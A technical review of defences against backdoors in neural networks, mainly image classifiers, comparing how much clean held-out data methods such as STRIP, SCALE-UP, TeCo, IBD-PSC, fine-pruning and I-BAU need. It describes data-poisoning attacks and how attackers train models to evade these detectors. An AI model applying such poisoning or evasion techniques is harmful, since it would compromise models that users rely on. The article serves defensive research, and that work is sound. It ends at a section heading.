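# Backdoor defences that need clean held-out data, and what works when it is scarce

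## Backdoors, and why defences ask for clean data

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017, and the first defences from 2018. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, most commonly about image classifiers.

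Some of these methods search the training data for signs of tampering, some repair the finished model, and some screen inputs while the model is in use. Many need clean data, meaning samples the defender knows are free of triggers. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature. Researchers call this data the base set, the auxiliary dataset or the clean set. It is usually small, and a real defender may not have any.

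### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, added a small yellow square near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". After training on both the originals and the altered copies, the network recognised ordinary stop signs but classified stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. To test this outside the dataset, they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

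The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and the altered copies are poisoned samples. Triggers can be much harder to spot than a sticker. An attacker can blend a faint second image into the whole picture, warp it slightly, or, in text, insert a particular phrase. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every input. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the image but leaves its correct label in place, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. An attacker with enough access can also insert a backdoor by tampering with the training code or editing the model's weights directly.

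Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Researchers often compute ASR only over inputs from other classes, as *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) does. If the target class is speed-limit signs, for example, even a model without a backdoor should classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. In the traffic-sign experiment, the backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, and an ASR of 90.3%.

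A defender wants both a low ASR and undamaged clean accuracy, and either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that answers "warning sign" to every input has an ASR of zero against this attack, but its clean accuracy is too low for it to be useful.

An ordinary acceptance test could detect only the gap between 89.3% and 90.0%, and nobody would reject a model over that. A clean test set contains no yellow squares, so measuring accuracy on it never triggers the backdoor. Gu and colleagues themselves note that validation on clean data is not enough to detect the attack. To help against a backdoor, clean data must therefore be used for more than measuring accuracy.

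### What a clean set is for

Papers tend to assume in a single line that "the defender has a small clean dataset". Defences use such a dataset in four different ways, and only some of them need correct labels. This matters because unlabelled images are often far easier to get than labelled ones.

One use of clean data is as reference material for testing an input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), for instance, blends each incoming image with held-out clean images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. It doesn't use the clean images' labels. Clean images can also help to test a whole model. In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all the clean images to that class when pasted onto them. A class that needs a suspiciously small pattern is probably the attacker's target. This search can also run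 without labels, because it uses only the candidate target class and not the images' true classes. Other comparisons do need labels, such as the poisoned-sample detector in *SCR* (2026), which uses a small labelled reference set.

A test of this kind produces a score, and the defender must calibrate it by choosing a threshold that separates normal scores from suspicious ones. A defender normally has no triggered inputs, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The defender runs the test on the clean set and sets the threshold so that the test rejects only a chosen share of clean inputs, say 1%. That share is the false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs that the test accepts, stays unknown because estimating it would take triggered inputs. Calibration needs no labels, but it does need many clean samples. With only 100, a 1% threshold set by simple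 counting depends on one sample.

Retraining is the most demanding use of clean data. The defender changes the suspect model's weights in the hope that the trigger stops working. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues ordinary training on the clean set. Every sample needs a label because this training compares each prediction with the right answer. Pruning methods delete parts of the network, commonly using the clean set to choose what to delete and then to fine-tune what remains. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for labels by using distillation, which trains a partly re-initialised student model to imitate the suspect model's outputs on clean images.

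Besides being clean, samples for retraining usually have to be in-distribution, which means they come from the same source as the clean part of the model's training set. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that removal methods generally assume such data. Cleanness is essential because retraining can teach the backdoor again if images with the trigger and the target label slip into the set.

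Finally, the defender needs labelled clean samples to measure the repaired model's clean accuracy and check that it still does its work. These should not be the samples used for retraining, since a model tends to do better on examples it has just been trained on, so a small clean set has to be split into two even smaller ones. The defender cannot measure ASR, because they do not know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Researchers can report ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves and can add the trigger to as many test images as they like.

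Methods for training under label noise, where some labels are wrong but there is no trigger, often rely on a trusted set too. Zeng and colleagues, for example, run MW-Net, a robust training method, with 100 trusted images on a dataset with randomly flipped labels.

### Three defenders who may have no clean set

Gu and colleagues describe two ways a user can end up with a model that someone else trained. The user can send an architecture and a dataset to an outside trainer and get back the weights, or download a finished model from an online repository. A user who outsourced the training supplied the dataset and can hold some of it back as clean data, but one who downloaded a model, or bought one that a vendor trained on its own data, may have nothing comparable. Chen and colleagues note that companies often train on proprietary datasets that they do not release, and that platforms offering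 models for download often do not publish the training data. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) gives privacy as another reason a dataset may stay closed.

Most research addresses this defender. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model after training. They call access to clean training data unrealistic where large communities of users share models, as on Hugging Face. They suggest that researchers make the weaker assumption that the defender has samples from the same distribution as the training set, but not the exact training examples.

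The holder of an untrusted dataset has not trained the model yet and controls the whole process, from the architecture to the training method. This defender has plenty of data but cannot tell which part of it is clean. Zeng and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train only on untrusted data, scraped from the internet or bought from vendors. As an example of the scale, they cite CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Unless a trusted supplier can provide the clean set, the defender has to pick it out of the same data that may be poisoned.

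Recent papers differ in what data they let the defender use. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) allows no samples beyond the suspect dataset. *SCR* assumes similar conditions but adds a small labelled reference set. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes a clean validation set of, for example, ten samples per class. All three papers deal with a poisoned training set, but these assumptions make the problems different, so a reader should check this part of the threat model (the statement of what attacker and defender can do) before comparing their scores.

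*The operator of a deployed model* can send it inputs and read its outputs, perhaps through a cloud service, but cannot retrain it without access to the weights. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, assumes a strict version of this position, in which the defender has no training data, no examples of triggered inputs, and nothing to work from except the input that has just arrived. Gao and colleagues also treat the model as a black box but let the defender keep a small held-out set of clean samples. An operator sees a steady stream of real inputs, but they are unlabelled, and the operator does not know which of them, if any, carry the trigger.

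### What 5% means

The clean-data budget is the size of the clean set. Papers usually state it as a share of the training data, commonly 5%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under shared conditions, uses 5% for fine-tuning and several related methods. Pang and colleagues say several established removal methods need 1% to 5%. Guan and colleagues say Neural Cleanse, the best-known trigger-reconstruction defence, needs 10%, but *BackdoorBench* runs it on 5%.

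A small percentage of a training set can still be many images. CIFAR-10, the standard test dataset in this field, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so 5% is 2,500 labelled images, or 250 per class, and 1% is 500. Ten images per class make 100. The few-shot setting of Guan and colleagues allows one image per class, or 10 in all, which is 0.02% of the training set. If a repair were checked on 10 images, the measured accuracy could change only in steps of ten percentage points.

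The same share can also give a defender different amounts of data on different datasets, in total or per class. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so 5% leaves only 25 images per class. ImageNet-1K has more than a million training images, so 5% is over 50,000, which is more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The total number of clean images and the number per class are better guides to whether a defender could meet the requirement.

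Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made one of the clean sets in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* by setting aside 5% of the original training set, then poisoning the remaining 95% and training the victim model on it. The reserved 5% is therefore free of triggers, from the same source as the training data, and already labelled. A defender who gets the model only after training cannot reserve data this way.

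### Which defences need which data

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts defences partly by whether they need access to the model's internals or only its outputs, and to the training data or only the deployed model. The table below combines access with the data the defender must supply, and includes three approaches that need no real samples. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, calculate from the weights which channels of a network could react most strongly to small input changes, and prune those. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a detector that queries the model's head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores. Chen and colleagues use model inversion to reconstruct plausible training images from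 the model, then retrain it on those images.

| Defence family | Access to the model | Data the defender supplies | Correct labels needed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending an input with clean images | Queries only | Clean images | No | Gao and colleagues |
| Purifying each input by itself | Queries only | None beyond the input | No | *ODPure* |
| Fine-tuning, or pruning followed by fine-tuning | Weights | Clean set, often 1–5% of the training data | Yes | Pang and colleagues |
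| Reconstructing a trigger, then training against it | Weights | Clean set | For the training step | Wu and colleagues |
| Distillation on unlabelled images | Weights | Clean images | No | Pang and colleagues |
| Model inversion, then retraining | Weights | No real samples, but a pretrained image generator | No; each image is generated for a chosen class | Chen and colleagues |
| Pruning from the weights alone | Weights | None | No | Zheng and colleagues |
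| Probing the head | Queries to the head | None | No | *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* |
| Comparing training samples with a clean reference set | Control of training | Suspect dataset and a small clean set | Yes, for the clean set | *SCR* |
| Training that keeps the backdoor from forming | Control of training | Suspect dataset only | No trusted labels | *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* |

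Defences that use no data often need more access to the model. Pruning from the weights alone can be done by someone who has downloaded the model, but not by a customer of a cloud service. Probing the head doesn't require the weights, but it needs an interface that accepts internal features, which a service that takes only whole images doesn't provide.

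## Entropy tests on incoming inputs, with and without clean samples

An operator who can query a deployed model but not change it can test each input before acting on the model's answer. Such a test leaves the backdoor in place but tries to catch the inputs that trigger it. Later papers usually compare their own tests with STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation". STRIP uses clean images to perturb each input and to set its threshold, and setting the threshold takes far more of them.

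### How STRIP scores an input

A trigger that works on every image is useful to an attacker, but it also gives the defender a sign to look for. If the trigger overrides the rest of the image, the model's prediction should stay the same however much the defender disturbs it.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and labels any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. They blended an image of an 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The predictions varied widely when the 8 had no square, but the model predicted 7 for every blend when the square was present.

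For each incoming image, STRIP makes N copies, blends each copy with a different held-out image, and sends the blends to the model. For blend n, the model returns a probability y_i for each of its M classes. STRIP computes the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, which measures how unsure the model is, and averages it over the blends:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i \qquad\qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

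The entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class. It reaches its maximum, log₂ M (3.32 for ten classes), when the model spreads its probability evenly across all M classes. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below the threshold.

The formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction and does not compare the predictions with each other. A clean image would also get a low score if the model classified its blends confidently but differently. In practice, predictions on blended clean images are usually uncertain, so clean images still score higher than backdoored ones. STRIP needs the model's probabilities to compute the score, and a service that returns only a label doesn't provide them.

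Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per input in their main experiments. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, 10 were enough to separate every clean input from every triggered one. With 10 blends, the test took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. To choose the number of blends, a defender can increase it until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies stops changing much, which requires no triggered inputs.

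The same idea works outside vision with a different way of disturbing the input. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP to audio and to text, where they replaced some of the words. At an FRR of 3%, their method, STRIP-ViTA, had an average FAR of 1.1% on text and 3.55% on audio. It still needs a small set of clean validation samples.

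### From clean entropies to a threshold

The defender fits a normal distribution to the entropies of trigger-free images, which need no labels, and sets the threshold at the percentile equal to the chosen FRR. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the mean minus 2.326 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of the models in the table below.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean entropy | Standard deviation | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
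|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.1% | 1.85% | Not reported |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports a false acceptance rate (FAR) below 1% at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%. That holds on average, but on MNIST with the square trigger, 1.85% of triggered inputs got through. Raising the FRR to 3% reduced the FAR in that case to 0.75%.

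Each deployed model needs its own calibration, because the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten between datasets and also differ between the two CIFAR-10 models. Using the other CIFAR-10 model's threshold of 0.38 for the small-trigger model would raise its FRR from 1% to about 2.5%.

### How many clean samples the threshold takes

The clean-data budget matters here because the defender has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation. Take the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, and suppose that its clean entropies really are normal with mean 0.97 and standard deviation 0.30. The correct 1% threshold is

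$$0.97 - 2.326 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27$$

The paper's table gives 0.28, a difference that rounding can explain. A defender with n calibration samples gets an estimate of this threshold, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 2.326^2/2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 1 under the root comes from the error in the mean, and the larger term comes from the error in the standard deviation. The next table shows the range the threshold would fall in for 95% of calibrations, and the share of clean inputs the operator would then actually reject.

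| Calibration samples | Standard error of the threshold | Where the threshold falls | True FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.1% to 7% |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.35% to 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.24 to 0.31 | 0.7% to 1.4% |

With 20 samples, an operator aiming for a 1% FRR might reject one clean input in 14, or one in 1,000. On this model, the error would affect only the number of false alarms. The lowest entropy of any clean test image was 0.029, and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, so even a threshold of 0.02 would catch every triggered image. On MNIST with the square trigger, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlap, and a threshold that is too low lets triggered inputs through. Without triggered inputs, the defender cannot tell which case applies.

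The normal curve is also only an approximation. Gao and colleagues justify it by the shape of their histograms, but a 1% threshold depends on the lowest 1% of scores, which is 20 of their 2,000 images. The fitted curve can also put the threshold below zero, and the test would then flag nothing because entropy is never negative. They report that this happens for the MNIST model with the square at an FRR of 0.05%. It can also happen at 1% when the calibration set is small. If that model's clean entropies are normal with the mean and standard deviation in the table, about one in five calibrations on 20 samples would produce a negative threshold.

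Conformal calibration uses only the order of the entropy scores, so it doesn't assume they are normally distributed. If a defender has 99 clean calibration images and receives a new clean input from the same source, each of the 100 images is equally likely to have the lowest entropy. A rule that flags the new input only when it scores below all 99 therefore has a 1% chance of rejecting it, whatever the distribution. With fewer than 99 samples, no rule of this kind can flag inputs and keep the FRR as low as 1%. With 20, the strictest rule that can still flag an input has an FRR of 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

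This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 samples, the true FRR falls between about 0.03% and 3.7% for 95% of calibration sets, a wider range than the normal fit gives with 100. The defender needs 299 samples to be 95% confident that the true FRR is no higher than 1%. A defender with only a few dozen samples has to rely on the normal assumption or accept a higher FRR.

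### A contaminated or mismatched calibration set

A few triggered images in the calibration set can stop the test from detecting triggered inputs, which is a risk for anyone who calibrates on live traffic because they lack held-out data. Triggered images have entropies close to zero, so they lower the estimated mean and raise the estimated standard deviation, both of which lower the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 example, 8 triggered images among 100 move the 1% threshold from 0.27 to below zero. The conformal rule is even more fragile. With 99 samples, its threshold is the lowest score in the set, so a single triggered image would set it to almost zero.

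A threshold set on clean calibration images can also be wrong if those images differ from the ones the model receives in use. Both the normal fit and the conformal guarantee assume that the two sets come from the same source. Suppose the live images are simpler, so the model's predictions are more confident and the average entropy is 0.67 instead of 0.97. With the threshold still at 0.27, the FRR would rise from 1% to about 9%. Collecting more calibration images from the old source would not help, since it would only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely. The operator might notice the extra alarms but could not easily tell them from an attack.

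### Triggers that blending does not expose

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image, but a source-specific trigger works only on images from classes the attacker has chosen. To plant one, the attacker also adds the trigger to training images of the other classes and leaves their labels correct. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes. Its ASR was 98.2% on those classes but 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Blending a triggered image from a source class with a ship or a truck can therefore weaken the backdoor, so that the entropy rises as it would for a clean image.

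Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against these triggers. They noticed that clean and triggered inputs still had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need known triggered inputs to use that difference. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, measured the failure with AUROC, the probability that a test scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. STRIP reached 0.617 against source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10.

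STRIP also does poorly against some triggers that aren't solid patches. In the same experiments, its AUROC was 0.989 against a simple patch, but 0.475 against WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 0.498 against ISSBA, which generates a different, invisible pattern for each image. Blending probably destroys the fine patterns that make up these triggers. STRIP can still detect a transparent patch. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on a patch that was 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.1% of the inputs containing it, at an FRR of 0.5%.

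An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues tested this by blending each poisoned image with ten random training images, giving the blends random labels, and adding them to the training set. The model learned to make uncertain predictions on blended triggered images, so their entropies became similar to those of blended clean images. The attack success rate was still 99.95%.

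The attack also raised the entropies of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32. An operator who looked at the calibration scores before fitting a curve to them would see that something was wrong with the model, even with only 20 clean samples. But random labels are a crude choice. An attacker could look for labels that raise the entropy of triggered inputs only to the usual level for clean ones, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

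### Three tests that need less clean data

Later detectors alter the image or the model without blending in held-out images. SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, makes five brighter copies of an input by multiplying all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at the maximum brightness. It flags the input if the share of copies that keep the original label exceeds a threshold, because triggered images tend to stay in the target class while clean ones tend to change class as they wash out. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, so it works on services where STRIP cannot.

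The basic version uses no clean data. Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images from some classes are more likely than others to keep their predicted label when brightened, which causes false alarms. Their second version corrects each score with the mean and standard deviation for the predicted class, estimated from 100 clean images per class, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet. This raised the average AUROC over six attacks from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. A defender who has to collect those images could reasonably skip them, at least for ranking inputs.

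*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which also works from predicted labels alone. TeCo applies 15 common kinds of image corruption, such as Gaussian noise, to the input, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the first level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

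A clean image usually loses its label at a similar level under every corruption, so its score is low. A trigger may survive every level of some corruptions but fail at the first level of others. If seven corruptions changed the label at level 1 and eight never changed it, the score would be about 2.5, near the maximum. The test needs many queries, with up to 75 corrupted copies of each input.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) changes the model rather than the image. Batch-normalisation layers standardise a network's internal features, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. IBD-PSC multiplies both numbers by 1.5 in the last few of these layers. As the features grow, clean images drift away from their original class, while triggered images mostly stay in the target class. IBD-PSC makes five modified models, each with one more scaled layer than the one before, and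 averages the probability they assign to the original model's predicted label. It flags the input if the average exceeds 0.9.

The defender decides where to begin by scaling more and more layers until the model misclassifies over 60% of a small clean set, which needs labels so that the defender can count errors. Hou and colleagues use 100 clean images. The size of this set hardly affected detection of most attacks, but for one attack that edits the weights directly, detection stabilised only at 100 images. The method also requires access to the weights and a network with batch normalisation, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model better than a customer of a cloud service.

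### Detection results side by side

Hou and colleagues ran all four tests on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Attack and trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blend: faint second image | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| PhysicalBA: patch that varies in place and look | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
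| IAD: different pattern for each input | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet: slight warp | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA: invisible pattern for each input | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| BATT: rotation by 16 degrees | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

IBD-PSC had the best result in every row, but its developers ran the comparison. Results for the same method can also vary a lot between papers. SCALE-UP scored 0.672 against WaNet here and 0.918 in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger network and trained the backdoored models differently. STRIP did badly against WaNet and ISSBA in both papers, but the papers share an author, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

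TeCo does worst against the faint second image, with an AUROC of 0.675. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its AUROC fell to 0.690 against rotation, perhaps partly because a rotated image has no added pattern for the corruptions to damage. On the same subset, SCALE-UP's AUROC against IAD was only 0.322, so it tended to give clean images higher suspicion scores than triggered ones.

### Thresholds without a calibration set

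AUROC compares scores without a threshold, so a method can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold its operator picks. For example, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.962 against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but at the threshold Hou and colleagues used, it rejected 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 73% of those from the target class. For each of the eight attacks in that experiment, it rejected at least 18% of clean images from ordinary classes.

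The operator could choose a stricter threshold, but five brightened copies allow only six possible scores, from none unchanged to all five, so there may be no setting with an FRR near 1%. Liu and colleagues describe TeCo as needing no clean data, which is true of computing its score. But the defender must supply the threshold above which TeCo flags an input, and measuring the FRR at that threshold requires clean images, as it does for STRIP.

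IBD-PSC comes with a fixed threshold of 0.9, which Hou and colleagues used for all datasets. They also ran it on models without a backdoor, where every alarm is false. The FRR was 2.1% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, 6.1% to 7.0% on GTSRB and 0.3% to 0.4% on the ImageNet subset, so it varied by a factor of about 20 between datasets even though the threshold stayed the same. An operator can estimate the FRR only roughly from the 100 clean images that the method already requires. On GTSRB, about six of them would trigger false alarms. On the ImageNet subset, most likely none would, but that result would also be quite likely if the true rate were 1%.

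The false rejection rate (FRR) also depends on the image's class. Against WaNet, IBD-PSC rejected 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images from ordinary classes but 69% of clean images from the target class. Hou and colleagues write that IBD-PSC separates clean from triggered inputs regardless of the clean inputs' class. That fits their result for the BadNets patch, where 0.2% of clean target-class images were rejected, but not the WaNet result. If a tenth of the live images belong to the target class, the overall FRR is about 14%. If half of them do, it is 39%. An operator whose calibration images have a different mix of classes from the live traffic will therefore get the wrong estimate, and the operator doesn't know which class is the target. Reporting false alarms separately for each predicted class would at least show the problem, but it requires enough clean images in every class.

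### Attacks on the newer tests

SCALE-UP relies on the model having learned the trigger so thoroughly that it still works when the image is brightened. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give brightened triggered images their correct labels while keeping the backdoor for unbrightened ones. SCALE-UP's AUROC against this model was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. A little random noise stopped this attack's trigger from working but barely affected an ordinary backdoor. An operator could add noise to every input as a second defence, though an attacker who expected this might train against it too.

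Some failures happen without any such effort. Brightening has no effect on pixels that are already black or white, so clean images made mostly of these pixels keep their label and look suspicious. It can also hide a white patch trigger by turning the area around it white. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suggest that models overfit the clean images and predict their labels as consistently as they predict the target label when the trigger is present. Hou and colleagues give the same explanation for the higher FRR of IBD-PSC on GTSRB.

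An attacker can also poison fewer images and accept a less reliable backdoor. Hou and colleagues tested WaNet with a poisoning rate of 1%, which lowered its ASR to 28.6%, and measured detection only on the triggered inputs that fooled the model. STRIP caught 3% of them with an FRR of 10%, and SCALE-UP caught 42% with an FRR of 35%. TeCo and IBD-PSC both caught all of them, but TeCo, which uses no clean images for its score, had a lower FRR (7%, compared with 13% for IBD-PSC).

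To attack IBD-PSC, Hou and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep classifying clean images correctly after the scaling. They combined three triggers with four weights for this extra goal. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 11 of the 12 cases and fell to 0.819 in the other, which used WaNet. They credit the layer-selection step, which usually picked different layers from those the attacker had trained against. The 100 clean images therefore also help against this attack, because without them the defender would have to scale a fixed set of layers that the attacker could anticipate.

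*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack called Grond, whose trigger is a perturbation that carries features of the target class. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC both failed to detect Grond, though they detected three older attacks in the same experiments. This is probably because a triggered image resembles a real member of the target class to the model, so scaling affects the model's prediction much as it would for a clean image.

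Unequal class sizes in the training data weaken both tests as well. *RPP* (2026) compared detectors of poisoned samples on balanced and imbalanced training data. With equal class sizes, IBD-PSC caught 99.4% of samples with the BadNets patch and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean ones. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it caught 51.7% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. SCALE-UP's detection rate fell from 100% to 67.3%, and its false positive rate rose from 19.3% to 54.1%. Most benchmark datasets have classes of equal or similar size, but many real ones don't, so published detection rates may be too optimistic for a deployed model.

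More recent detectors still need clean samples. *TED++* (2025), which screens an input's internal features layer by layer, names IBD-PSC and its predecessor TED as the most effective earlier defences, and praises IBD-PSC for working with few validation samples. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) applies scaling to text-to-image models. Its detector, SET, scales the attention layers through which the prompt steers the image, by factors from 0.2 to 20, and records how the model's internal response shifts. It learns the normal range of these shifts from clean samples and flags inputs that fall outside it. The paper calls this reference set small, but the default is 1,000 clean samples, ten times as many as IBD-PSC uses.

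## Retraining on a small clean set, and what happens as it shrinks

A defender who has the weights can try to remove the backdoor by retraining on clean data, instead of screening inputs for the trigger. The main methods all do worse as the clean set shrinks. Some stop removing the backdoor, and others remove it but ruin the model. With 50 clean images, one well-known method fails to remove the backdoor and also ruins the model.

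### Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation

Plain fine-tuning acts on the trigger only indirectly. As the weights change, the link between the trigger and the target class may fade because no training example reinforces it. But a backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so the training error is small and the weights tend to change little.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, therefore matters a great deal. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned eight CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets patch backdoor on a 5% clean set. A learning rate of 0.02 reduced the ASR to 5% or less in only two models, which lost an average of 1.2 points of clean accuracy. A rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor from all eight, but they lost 4.3 points.

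Fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, deletes part of the network before retraining it. It assumes that the backdoor uses channels (the network's feature detectors) that clean images rarely activate. The defender runs the clean set through the model, measures how strongly each channel responds, deletes the weakest ones, and fine-tunes the rest to recover the lost accuracy. The defender has to guess what share of the channels to delete. Xu and colleagues removed the backdoor from three of eight models by deleting 10% of the channels in each of the larger layers, and from all eight by deleting 20% or more.

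Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, uses the clean set twice. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the suspect model, which becomes the teacher, then trains the original model as the student. The student has to predict the correct labels and also match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the network's features respond:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} \lVert a_\ell(\text{student}) - a_\ell(\text{teacher}) \rVert^2$$

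Here a_ℓ is the attention map at stage ℓ of the network, and β sets how much the match counts. The method depends on fine-tuning to weaken the teacher's backdoor first. Xu and colleagues found that their first teacher, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, still had its backdoor intact, so they replaced it with one trained at 0.05. They could see the problem because they knew the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

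### Adversarial neuron pruning and I-BAU

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), also from 2021, looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive. In a backdoored network, small changes to the weights can push clean images into the target class. ANP searches for the changes that do the most damage, then deletes neurons so that such changes do less. In simplified form, its objective is

$$\min_{m} \; \alpha\, L(m \circ w) + \beta \max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta) \circ w\big)$$

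L is the average error on the clean set, and w stands for the weights. The mask m has one value per neuron, 1 to keep it or 0 to delete it, and δ changes each neuron's weights by a fraction of at most ε. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second penalises sensitivity to these weight changes.

I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) searches for changes to the image instead. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, define the repaired weights as

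$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The clean set has n images x_i with correct labels y_i, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches for a single pattern δ, no larger than C, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. Any wrong class counts as an error, since the defender doesn't know the attacker's target. The outer loop then changes the weights so that the model labels the images correctly even with the pattern added. The two loops alternate because the changed model may be vulnerable to a different pattern.

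Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs, finds a separate perturbation for each image. I-BAU uses the same one for all of them because a trigger has to work on any image. Zeng and colleagues first tried alternating the two steps with an existing method for finding such patterns, but the results were erratic over 20 runs. I-BAU updates the weights with a more complete gradient. If H is the average error in the formula above, the gradient is

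$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta) + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$$

The first term measures how the error changes with the weights if the pattern stays the same. The second accounts for the pattern changing in response to the weights. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, the second term would be zero, but the inner loop stops after a limited number of steps and rarely reaches such a maximum.

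### Why a small clean set causes failures

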